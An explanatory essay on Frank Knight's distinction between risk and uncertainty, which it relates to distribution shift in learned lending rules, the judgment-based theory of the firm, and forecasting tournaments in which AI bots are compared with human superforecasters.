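# Knightian uncertainty and entrepreneurial judgment as a limit on learned decision rules

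## Risk, uncertainty and rules learned from data

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome whose probability nobody has measured. The American economist Frank Knight contrasted it with risk, where a probability is calculated or comes from counting many similar cases. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why business owners earn profits. He argued that competition turns a loss of known frequency into an ordinary cost, so profit must come from decisions for which no frequency exists. Such decisions call for judgment, which means choosing without a rule that anyone could write down and check in advance.

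Some scholars of entrepreneurship have since also argued that Knightian uncertainty limits what computer programs can decide using rules learned from past cases. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) mentions this claim among the idea's present-day applications. Learned rules can fail when conditions change, a problem machine-learning researchers already call distribution shift. The entrepreneurship scholars may have found a separate limit, or they may have described the same problem in older terms. Settling this requires knowing how each group uses its terms.

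### Three routes to a probability

The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die is one in six. Knight thought it absurd to throw the die several hundred thousand times to find this out, because anyone can calculate it beforehand. He added that businesses practically never face hazards whose probability can be calculated this way.

Nobody can work out from general principles how many buildings in a city will burn next year, so an insurer counts how many burned in the past and bases its premiums on that count. An owner still cannot tell whether his own building will burn, but across thousands of policies the loss becomes a nearly fixed cost. Knight took a neater example from an earlier writer, von Mangoldt, in which a practically constant share of any producer's champagne bottles bursts and the producer adds the loss to the price along with labour and materials.

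Counting past cases to estimate a probability works only if the cases resemble one another. A timber warehouse and a stone church differ more than two throws of a die do, so insurers split buildings into ever finer groups and adjust the rate within a group for the peculiarities of a particular building. Knight noticed that however finely insurers split the groups, they can be confident that past proportions will hold in future only if they first judge that nothing systematic lies behind the remaining differences.

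For some decisions there is, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer calculates what he can, then makes an estimate, and may express his confidence in it as a fraction. Knight thought it a serious mistake to read that fraction as an objective probability, because there is no group of similar decisions from which to calculate one.

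In Knight's account, the difference between estimates and counted probabilities is one of degree. He conceded that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so anyone willing to accept a loose enough resemblance can always group cases into a class. One could count the factory extensions that paid off, although Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result. One could also collect a person's past judgments on all sorts of questions and see how often they were right. Knight believed that people constantly do a rough version of this when they decide whom to trust with a business. Machine learning is designed to find useful resemblances between cases, and if it does so better than earlier methods, it might move the line between estimates and counted probabilities.

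### Missing numbers and missing outcomes

Readers of Knight disagree about what a decision-maker lacks under uncertainty. On the weaker reading, the decision-maker can list every possible outcome and lacks only the probabilities. The Actuary Magazine's *Beyond Risk Management* quotes a 2017 finance textbook that defines uncertainty this way. Decision theorists call this situation ambiguity and have worked out rules for choosing under it. On the stronger reading, the list of outcomes is also incomplete.

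Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to illustrate an incomplete list of outcomes. A European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. A gambler who has only ever heard of the European game will give each of his 37 numbers a chance of 1 in 37 when he plays on an American wheel. These chances add up to one, so he notices nothing wrong, but each is slightly too high and he has given 00 no chance at all. More careful arithmetic would not help him, because he has never imagined that outcome. A gambler who knows about 00 but wrongly believes that the wheel is European makes a different mistake, because he has imagined the outcome and ruled it out.

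Barth and Schreft (2025) observe in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* that Knight never states whether the decision-maker knows the set of possible events, though he implies that the decision-maker does. Townsend and colleagues conclude the opposite from Knight's drafts, seminar notes and correspondence, arguing that he believed the future is really undetermined, which makes the set of possibilities unknowable. They give good evidence for his belief in an undetermined future, but the unknowable set is their own inference. The manufacturer's case does not depend on that inference, since he could list every level of profit and loss and still have no table of similar cases to consult. But Knight describes risk as harmless when the businessman knows all the alternative possibilities and can ascertain the probability of each, so uncertainty could arise if either condition fails.

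Machine-learning papers have added to the confusion. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) takes Knightian uncertainty to mean roughly "unknown unknowns", events that nobody thought to prepare for. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) uses the term more loosely, equating it with epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. The gambler would eventually see a 00 if he watched more spins, but a manufacturer cannot collect more samples of a decision that he faces once.

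An older objection is that the probabilities are never missing. A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something, and an observer can infer it from the odds at which that person would bet. It requires no count of similar cases, only that the person's probabilities be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti set out this view between the wars against Knight and John Maynard Keynes, as SUERF's *radical uncertainty* recounts, and in the following decades economists gave up the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The objection is strong against the weaker reading, because a manufacturer who would accept some bets on his new plant and refuse others has, in effect,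 a subjective probability. But that probability reflects only his belief, and events may not match it. The stronger reading is harder to dismiss this way, since people can't offer odds on events that no one has conceived of.

### How a lender learns a rule

Consider a lender who wants a rule for granting loans. She starts with a table of past loans, the training cases. Each row describes one borrower by income, debts, credit history and the purpose of the loan, and a last column records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A computer then searches a large family of formulas that turn the description into a probability of default. It scores a formula by how close its probabilities come to what happened, averages the score over all the rows, and adjusts the formula until the average stops improving. With x for a borrower's description, y for the outcome, f for the formula and s for the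 score, the computer looks for the f that gives the highest value of

(1/n) Σ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

over the n loans in the table.

The lender still has to turn a probability into a decision, and she does this with expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If she gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, a loan with a 15% chance of default has an expected value of 0.85 × $1,000 − 0.15 × $4,000, or $250. The expected value falls to zero at a 20% chance of default, so her learned decision rule is to lend below 20% and refuse above it.

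The procedure uses only past loans, so to rely on the formula the lender must also assume that next year's loans will come from the same process as the loans in the table. If they do, and if the formula scores well on past loans that she kept out of the fitting, she can expect a similar average on new loans, for the same reason that an insurer can expect a steady number of fires. Lehman and colleagues point out that the standard theory of supervised learning (training on examples with known outcomes) includes this assumption. Reinforcement learning, in which a program acts repeatedly and training adjusts it towards the highest expected reward, usually relies on a similar assumption, that the program will be used in the environment in which it trained.

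Both set-ups describe a closed world, in which every possible situation and outcome is defined in advance. The lender's table, for example, has fixed columns and two outcomes. In an open world, new kinds of things appear that no column describes, such as new products, laws and frauds. Lehman and colleagues argue that programs in practical use face an open world because billions of people keep adding to it. They think Bayesian methods, which revise degrees of belief as evidence comes in, have the same problem, because the user must define the possible hypotheses beforehand. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say that anyone able to put a probability on the invention of the wheel would already have invented it.

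The example from finance is less clear-cut. Before the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, modellers of high-risk American mortgages assumed that defaults could not become highly correlated, and the industry optimised against the faulty model. Their mistake looks more like that of the gambler who wrongly ruled out 00 than that of the one who had never heard of it.

### What can change between the old loans and the new

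Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training cases and the process that produces the cases the rule is applied to. Statisticians usually describe each process by a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting a borrower with description x and outcome y. This equals P(x) × P(y | x), the mix of borrowers multiplied by the chance of each outcome for a borrower of a given description. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

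Suppose the lender starts advertising at universities. Her applicants become younger and poorer, but borrowers of any given description repay as reliably as before. Only P(x) has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. She can correct for much of it by reweighting her old data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) gives a formula for a change in the mix of loan products. It weights each old loan by its product's present share of the business divided by its past share. If student loans have gone from 5% of the business to 20%, each old student loan counts four times.

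If interest rates rise and borrowers with the same income default more often than they did, P(y | x) has changed, which is called concept shift or concept drift. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the outcomes in the table reflect the old link between income and repayment. The lender needs new outcomes, which arrive slowly because loans default over an extended period after the lender grants them, as a 2006 *Comment* on credit scoring explains. The two forms of shift are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, but when everyone's wage rises, an income that used to be high becomes average, so the link between income and repayment may change too.

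The share of borrowers who default can also change, while those who repay and those who default each look much as they did before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists this as prior probability shift, alongside covariate and concept shift. The default rate can change a lot in practice, whatever the cause. For *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained models on 134,804 loans made through the American platform LendingClub in 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% for the 2013 loans to 23.3% for those from 2016. The models still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched the actual default rates. With the gains and losses assumed above, a loan of average risk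 would have gone from an expected gain of $220 to an expected loss of about $165.

Shifting every loan's predicted log-odds by the same amount removed most of the error. Shoeibi and colleagues could choose that amount only because they already had the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when granting the loans. They could not identify the cause of the mismatch, and their method might have missed a subtler change in the link between borrowers and outcomes.

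Finally, the lender may begin to offer a kind of loan that her table never contained, such as loans against cryptocurrency. The reweighting formula then fails, because it would divide by the product's past share, which is zero. Wang leaves such products out of the comparison and recommends that the bank monitor them separately, perhaps with their own cut-offs, temporary limits on volume and, in time, their own model. This novelty is still mild, because "purpose of the loan" was already a column and the new product only adds an entry to it. If a government instead ordered a payment holiday, and thousands of loans counted as neither repaid nor defaulted, the lender would have to change how the table describes loans before anyone could compare the old distribution with the new one.

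Whether such a change is a distribution shift depends on how broadly one defines the term. Researchers often use quite narrow definitions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) names covariate shift and shift in the share of outcomes as the most popular assumptions, partly because they keep the computation manageable, and reports criticism that they are insufficient for common tasks. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows both the mix of cases and their link to outcomes to change, but defines the old and new distributions over the same space of inputs and the same space of outcomes. Under that definition, a shift changes how often things already described occur, and in what combinations. The payment holiday falls outside it until somebody adds the new outcome, so Knight's argument, at least on the stronger reading, may concern something the engineers'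 term does not cover. If distribution shift instead means any difference between past and future, it covers the manufacturer's decision by definition. The dispute is therefore whether, under the narrower definition, decisions like the manufacturer's contain anything that a change within variables already described cannot capture, and whether that is what makes a learned rule fail.

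## Knight's manufacturer and the judgment-based theory of the firm

A manufacturer considering whether to expand his factory must estimate what buyers will want once the new machines are running, because production takes time. He must also estimate the quantity and quality of what the machines will produce, which Knight treated as a separate source of uncertainty. The expansion is worth only the difference between what happens if he builds and what would happen if he didn't, so he has to estimate both.

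### An estimate of an estimate

Once the manufacturer has estimated how the extension will do, he has to decide how far to trust the estimate. Knight insisted that this is a second judgment. He disagreed with the economist Irving Fisher, who held that there was only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Knight thought that people's actions depend as much on their confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. A manufacturer who feels sure of a small gain may therefore be more willing to build than one who expects a large gain but distrusts his figures.

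Suppose the extension earns $200,000 if it succeeds and loses $300,000 if it fails, so its expected value is zero at a 60% chance of success. The manufacturer estimates the chance at 80%, but he is only 70% sure that his reasoning is sound. Knight wrote that the uncertainty a person feels in such a case is the product of the two ratios. Here the product is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is below 60%, so the manufacturer should not build.

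The multiplication leaves something out. It counts the extension as a failure whenever the reasoning is unsound, yet an extension can succeed for reasons its builder never thought of. If q is the chance of success when the reasoning is unsound, the laws of probability give a total chance of

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × q

If q is one half, the total is 71% and he should build. But the total can range from 56% to 86% depending on q, and he needs 60%. He can't use his calculations to estimate q, because he made them all on the assumption that the reasoning was sound.

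The manufacturer could look at the record of other people's factory extensions, but a shortage of cases is not the only problem. An author at the Mises Institute points out that a frequency within a class applies to an individual member only if the outcomes within the class are random. Insurers can work with this condition because they cannot tell from what they know about two similar houses which one will burn. The outcomes of factory extensions are not random in this way, because the reasons manufacturers extend their works, such as a rival's illness or a new railway, also affect whether the extension pays.

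The record may still be worth consulting, even though Knight expected the manufacturer to trust his own judgment far more. A chapter later, he wrote that the man in the street has little sense of what his opinions are worth and a deep-seated belief in his own luck. A manufacturer who ignores the record may be making a mistake. Researchers have since measured how accurate people's probabilities for one-off events are.

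### How an uninsurable decision produces profit

To explain profit, Knight imagined a society in which everyone knows the future. It might still have managers, but they would be labourers doing routine work for an ordinary wage. Nobody would earn a profit, because everyone bidding for workers and machines would know what these would yield and bid up their price until nothing was left over. Change would not create profit either, as long as people could foresee it. Fires and burst champagne bottles would also make no difference, because producers already count them as costs.

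Without that foresight, the manufacturer has to promise wages, rent and payment for materials before he knows what his goods will sell for. Suppose he promises $900,000 for the extension, including the fire premium. If the goods sell for $1,100,000, he has $200,000 left. If they sell for only $600,000, he must pay the remaining $300,000 from his own wealth. To calculate profit as Knight defined it, one must also subtract what the manufacturer's own work and capital could have earned elsewhere.

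The workers could agree to share these gains and losses with him, but Knight thought that they usually would not, given human nature. The manufacturer is unlikely to guarantee someone an income from work he cannot direct, and the workers will not take his direction without that guarantee. They accept his orders in return for a fixed wage, an arrangement Knight called a "double contract". The manufacturer therefore decides what the factory makes and bears the losses from his mistakes.

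The manufacturer's profit depends on what his rivals expect. Wages settle at what employers in general expect labour to be worth, and a manufacturer who expects more still pays only the going rate. If all employers had foreseen sales of $1,100,000, their bidding would have raised the cost of the extension to that sum and left him no profit. Knight therefore described profit as a margin of error on the part of those who failed to make the successful manufacturer pay more.

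Knight noted that in a population with plenty of courage and little ability, business owners as a class could also bid too much for labour and materials and make a net loss. So profit in his theory is not a regular fee for bearing uncertainty. Similarly, Bhide points out in *Frank Knight* that "no uncertainty, no profit" does not imply that more uncertainty brings more profit.

A single profit does not prove good judgment either. A poor golfer sometimes holes a twenty-foot putt and a good one sometimes misses from three feet, so only the proportion over many attempts shows who is better. A manufacturer gets few attempts, and hardly any two are alike.

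Later economists have disagreed about why some people become owners and others take wages. A common reading of Knight, on which Kihlstrom and Laffont based a formal model in 1979, is that owners are the people who mind risk least. It relies on his remark that the "confident and venturesome" insure the "doubtful and timid". In *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* (1993), Langlois and Cosgel say this reading is plainly wrong. They say that in Knight's account people specialise by their skill in judgment, and that the owner's guarantee of wages is a separable matter.

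Knight's text supports them on the guarantee, because he describes a wealthy backer who underwrites the wages and hires somebody else to run the business. It is less one-sided on skill, since he names both ability and confidence and says they work together. This matters because if owners needed only a tolerance for risk, anyone rich and calm enough could fill the role, and judgment would have no special part in the theory.

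### One decision taken alone

In his eighth chapter Knight conceded that when a person faces only an individual case, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". This seems to undo much of his distinction between the two. A manufacturer who feels 70% sure that his extension will succeed will do the same as one who has a reliable table showing that 70% of such extensions succeed.

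Knight immediately qualified this concession. Someone who knows the odds can bet on a different game each time and, over many bets, do as well as if he had stayed with one game, so a calculated probability is useful even for an event that never recurs. A person's errors of judgment also partly cancel over a lifetime, although he cannot separate his skill from his luck. The concession therefore holds only to the extent that someone treats a decision as isolated. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person doing that with known odds unless his whole fortune or his life were at stake.

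Milton Friedman, a former student of Knight's, went further and proposed treating people as if they assigned a probability to every event. In his 1962 textbook, which Bhide quotes, he wrote that he had left out the distinction between risk and uncertainty because he did not believe it was valid. He followed the statistician L. J. Savage, who held that probability is always personal. Kenneth Arrow had already remarked that Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities. Ellsberg likewise wrote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that there had always been a good deal of scepticism about whether Knight's distinction affected behaviour.

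The main argument on Friedman's side comes from Frank Ramsey and concerns a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose the manufacturer will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if his extension succeeds, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it fails. Only one ticket can pay, so he spends $1.20 to receive $1. Anyone whose personal probabilities obey the laws of probability avoids this kind of guaranteed loss.

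John Kay, writing for SUERF, answers that rational people do not bet on most things. They say they don't know, so a bookmaker can't make money from them. This answer works for horse races, but I doubt it helps the manufacturer much, because leaving the factory unchanged is also a choice.

Still, his choice reveals little about how likely he thinks success is. If he builds, an observer who assumes that he maximises expected value can infer only that he puts the chance of success at 60% or more, which could mean 61% or 95%. Avoiding a Dutch book does not narrow the range either, because it requires only that his probabilities for success and failure add up to 100%. 70% and 30% meet that condition, and so do 20% and 80%.

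Knight used an example that shows the difference between having a probability estimate and having a good one. One man knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet on red, the first man must treat the chances as even, while the second puts them at 75%. Suppose the first man sells tickets for 60 cents that pay a dollar on red. He expects to gain 10 cents on each, but on average he will lose 15. The buyer profits from the seller's error, much as a successful manufacturer profits from rivals who undervalue labour.

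Bhide argues that personal probabilities leave no room in economics for ignorance, mistakes and disagreements, such as a hung jury in a trial where all the evidence is circumstantial. Someone who studies entrepreneurs needs to account for all three.

Friedman has a good case against the claim that people facing uncertainty cannot act on a number, but Knight never made that claim. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, even count him among those who think people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. Friedman's reply does not address the claim about quality, which applies equally to learned rules. The lender's formula returns a probability for any borrower whose details she types in, including one unlike anybody in her table.

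### Why no insurer covers the extension

If the manufacturer's estimate is merely less reliable than an actuary's, an insurer might still cover him at a high enough price. Knight knew that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation and guaranteed the weather in places that had no weather records. The underwriters' own judgments served as the class of similar cases. When the underwriters were competent and cautious, their good and bad guesses about unrelated ventures offset one another, so the premiums covered the losses.

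Knight concluded that uniqueness alone cannot explain why nobody insures business decisions. He also cited moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care or misreport what happened. Whether the factory extension is profitable depends on how hard the manufacturer works to sell the goods, and on plans and doubts known only to him. An insurer can't inspect these the way it can inspect a building. It also can't rely on the manufacturer's record, because a working life is short and the regularity in one person's judgments shows up only afterwards.

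LeRoy and Singell interpret Knight's whole distinction between risk and uncertainty in this way. They take uncertainty to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection, where the people who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, similarly finds in Knight a second, largely overlooked explanation of the firm, based on moral hazard.

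Langlois and Cosgel accept that insurance fails here but trace the failure to a more basic cause than adverse selection. They argue that Knight's uncertainty begins when people lack even shared categories. In the standard economic model of adverse selection, sellers of used cars know better than buyers which cars are bad, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. Likewise, two parties can sign a contract about a house fire because they agree on what counts as one.

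An insurer writing a policy for the factory extension would have to define failure. If failure means sales below $900,000, the manufacturer can cause it himself by charging too much or changing the product. If the policy excludes losses that are his own fault, someone must later decide whether he should have foreseen a new competitor or a change in fashion. The parties could list the faults and misfortunes they have thought of, but they would still have to argue over any others.

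Moral hazard and missing categories both make the insurance policy hard to write, and Knight's text supports both explanations. He called the typical business risk uninsurable because it cannot be measured, and said it cannot be measured because nobody can classify it. He raised moral hazard a few lines later. LeRoy and Singell explain well why an outsider will not insure the manufacturer. They do less to explain why the manufacturer, who knows everything he might hide from an insurer, also cannot measure his own chances.

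A business that makes a hundred such decisions can reduce its uncertainty without an insurer, because it can expect some good guesses to offset bad ones. Knight thought this was an important reason why firms had grown so large. Shareholders gain in the same way when they spread their money over many companies.

Unlike Knight's manufacturer, a learned rule does not retire or make less effort once insured, and its owner can test it on thousands of past cases in an afternoon. But errors offset one another only when they are fairly independent. Knight remarked that fire insurers have trouble with this because fire spreads from one building to the next. Similarly, if a hundred firms use the same rule, a mistake in it can affect them all at once, so their hundred decisions may offer little more protection than one.

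### Judgment that needs assets

None of this yet explains why someone with good judgment should own a business instead of selling his judgment to one. Foss and Klein (2015), in *Introduction to a forum on the judgment-based approach to entrepreneurship*, describe a body of research that starts from this question. They distinguish it from two better-known ideas of the entrepreneur, Joseph Schumpeter's innovator and Israel Kirzner's alert discoverer of opportunities. In the judgment-based view, entrepreneurs own, control and combine assets with different attributes, and use them within a firm in the hope of profit.

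Differences between assets are essential to the theory. If all machines were interchangeable, there would be little to decide about them. But a press suits some jobs better than others and may have uses its owner has not yet thought of, so someone must choose how to use it before anyone knows which use is best.

Suppose the manufacturer has a plan for such a press but would prefer to sell the plan to a rich stranger. The stranger has no record of similar plans to judge it by. If the manufacturer explains enough to convince him, the stranger has the plan and no longer needs to pay. They could tie the price to future sales, but then the manufacturer shares the uncertainty and will want a say in how the stranger runs the plant. The plan will also need changing as events unfold, and no contract can list those changes in advance. But presses and labour have working markets, so it is easier for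 the manufacturer to buy or hire what he needs and carry out the plan himself.

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contracts about it leave open. According to Langlois and Cosgel, Grossman and Hart concluded that the asset should belong to the party whose control over it contributes most to the joint product. Langlois and Cosgel think Knight explains why contracts have gaps. People cannot name in advance the kinds of action that will become relevant, and somebody has to use judgment when those actions become relevant.

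Knight was less strict than Foss and Klein about ownership. He wrote in a note that an entrepreneur would not strictly have to own property, since he could conceivably guarantee the wages he promises by pledging his future earnings, but that in practice he would own some. In Knight's tenth chapter, the closest case to a pure entrepreneur is someone who borrows everything the business needs and hires a manager with complete discretion. Foss and Klein's claim that judgment requires ownership is therefore partly a claim about what lenders and workers will accept, and better ways of guaranteeing payment could weaken it.

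A hired manager who is free to make his own decisions also seems to be a counterexample, because he sells his judgment for a salary. In *Original and derived judgment* (2007), written with Kirsten Foss, they answer by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. Only owners exercise original judgment, which means deciding what to do with the assets, including whom to put in charge of them. An employee exercises derived judgment when an owner delegates some of these decisions to him, and they call such an employee a proxy-entrepreneur.

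The owner has to decide how much authority to delegate, which is difficult. A plant manager who may change the products without asking can respond to a customer the owner has never met, but he can also use that freedom to spend the firm's money on a pet project. The owner can use pay, rules and performance assessments to encourage useful initiative and discourage harmful initiative, but has to design them without knowing which situations will come up.

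Knight had described the same chain of delegation from the bottom up. Nobody can predict every movement a machine tender will have to make, because the material varies. But his foreman can judge quite accurately how well he handles such irregularities, and so pays him a fixed wage for doing so "as a matter of routine". The superintendent judges the foreman's ability to pick machine tenders, and so on up to the head of the company, whom the owners choose. Knight concluded that control in business consists mainly in selecting someone else to do the controlling.

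Knight used "routine" in an unusual sense. He applied it even to the work of a company's head, who faces new problems every day, because someone else has assessed the head's ability to deal with them and bears the consequences of choosing him. Foss and Klein give such a manager more credit by describing what he exercises as "derived judgment." Langlois and Cosgel go further and argue that in practice Knight's closest approximation to the entrepreneur is the top manager, who selects other managers and whose pay usually depends on results. Their reading fits some of Knight's passages better than others, since he also warned readers not to be misled by the superficial similarity between the daily work of a hired manager and that of a man in business for himself, who has chosen his own task.

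Under this account, a task can become routine even if no one can write down how to do it, as long as a superior can predict how well someone will do it. An owner could treat a learned rule this way, as he treats the machine tender, whether or not a computer program can hold derived or original judgment in Foss and Klein's sense. He would still have to decide whether the rule's results on past cases are good evidence about future ones.

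### The complaint that judgment is empty

An obvious objection to the theory is that if judgment means whatever remains after economists have written down all the rules they can, then by definition no rule can exercise judgment, and we learn nothing about rules. For example, Knight wrote that fire insurers still relied heavily on judgment to set rates, even after defining thousands of classes of building. If they had defined more classes, they would have relied on judgment less, and a defender of the theory could say that the newly classified cases had never really needed it.

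Bhide, who is sympathetic to Knight, similarly admits that data can neither support nor refute the original argument's link between uncertainty and true profit, because Knight defined both in terms that nobody can measure. The economist George Stigler, one of Knight's students, found that this part of the book lacked substantive structure.

Foss and Klein have replied partly by defining judgment. Their book *Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment* (2012) places it between following a formal rule and guessing at random. This rules out pure luck, but it still defines judgment by contrast with rules and guesses. Their better reply connects judgment with ownership, which anyone can observe. If nobody can buy judgment separately, the people who exercise it should own the assets concerned or work for someone who does. Langlois and Cosgel similarly predict, following Knight, that wherever a business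 needs judgment, we should find incomplete contracts and someone entitled to what is left over.

These are real predictions about firms, but we would expect much the same pattern from moral hazard alone. Langlois and Cosgel recount that Barzel, in another 1987 paper, argued that an asset should belong to the person whose behaviour is most costly to monitor. A lorry driver with a fixed route may own his lorry simply because nobody else can see how carefully he drives it. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases where the work is easy to watch but hard to plan for, or the reverse.

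Even a clear result there would be about who owns what. Evidence that owners exercise judgment does not show that a rule fitted to past cases would have led to worse decisions. To show that without circular reasoning, a defender of judgment would have to name a kind of decision in advance, let someone build the best rule they can for it, and compare the rule's results with the owners'.

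## Probabilities for one-off events in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments compare predictions rather than decisions. Organisers publish questions about events that will happen once or not at all, entrants answer with probabilities, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. If probabilities for unique events were meaningless, a forecaster's past scores should not help us predict their later ones.

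### From a question to a score

A tournament question needs an answer that nobody will dispute afterwards. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks for questions that will have an objective answer by a set date and a source that settles it. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is a poor question by this standard. A better one is whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

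The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for AI bots from January to April 2026 and described it in *FutureEval Spring Results*. One question asked whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March, and another asked for the average American petrol price in April. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus later looked up each answer (petrol cost $4.103 a gallon) and scored the forecasts. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions, including one whose wording was too ambiguous to settle.

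A common way to score yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Write p for the forecast as a fraction, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, and seven of them happen. Her score is

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives all ten events 90% gets the same score, because the three large misses cancel out the gain from the seven hits. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by saying 70% rather than a higher or lower number.

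A forecaster who gave 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happened, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). But she may know nothing about any particular event. In the Metaculus tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No, so an entrant could have answered 33% to every question without reading any of them and scored 0.22. To do much better, forecasters must also distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. If the first forecaster had given 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the other three, she would have scored 0.01.

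### Grouping forecasts by forecaster

OpenAI had never filed to list its shares before, so there was no past frequency to count. But we can count how often events happened when a forecaster gave them a 70% chance, even if the events were as unrelated as share listings, petrol and elections. If about 70 in 100 happened, then even for an event with no precedent, her next 70% forecast is based on a measured frequency, that of her own past forecasts.

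A calibration check groups one person's predictions by how confident the person felt. Knight came close to describing this method. He proposed collecting one person's past judgments, usually within a field the person knows. He then suggested grouping predictions by confidence, but dropped the idea because he worried that his inquiry might turn into "a catalogue of superstitions".

Knight said that the reliability of an estimate can only be found by tabulating cases, and that once someone has done that, the estimate becomes a statistical probability like the insurer's. He thought this was seldom possible, and a manufacturer leaves few decisions to tabulate. A bot on Metaculus, however, answered up to 297 scored questions in about three months.

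Some evidence suggests that such records carry over to new events. Metaculus picks its ten best bots by their scores on one set of questions, then tests them as a team on a different set. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten almost matched a team of human experts, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points a question. Choosing bots by their past scores would not have helped if those scores were only luck.

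People's skill seems to persist too. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, those with the best records, could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is stronger evidence of discrimination than of calibration.

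The broad claim that unique events can't have meaningful probabilities therefore looks wrong. But a forecaster's record is useful only if the next question resembles the earlier ones in ways that affect the forecaster's accuracy. The lender had to make a similar assumption about her loans. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and fuel prices may have no special talent for forecasting factory extensions.

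### Programs against expert humans

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pro forecasters, whom it chooses for their accuracy and clear explanations, since 2024. In spring 2026 ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median forecast of each team and compared the probabilities they had given to what actually happened. If the event occurred, the bots' score was

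100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots assigned a probability of about 41% where the Pros assigned 50%.

The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 its average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which makes a large advantage for the Pros unlikely. In the summer it was −0.26, a gap that Wilson found far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

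The bots that Metaculus runs itself search the news, then note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. Metaculus instructs them to lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most tournament questions but not for the occasional one where something really new is about to happen.

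ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes more programs but has a weaker human comparison. Like the Metaculus tournaments, it asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no program can have seen the answers in training, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was around 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker support for a tie.

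The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to account for the time since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving programs are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus series avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season.

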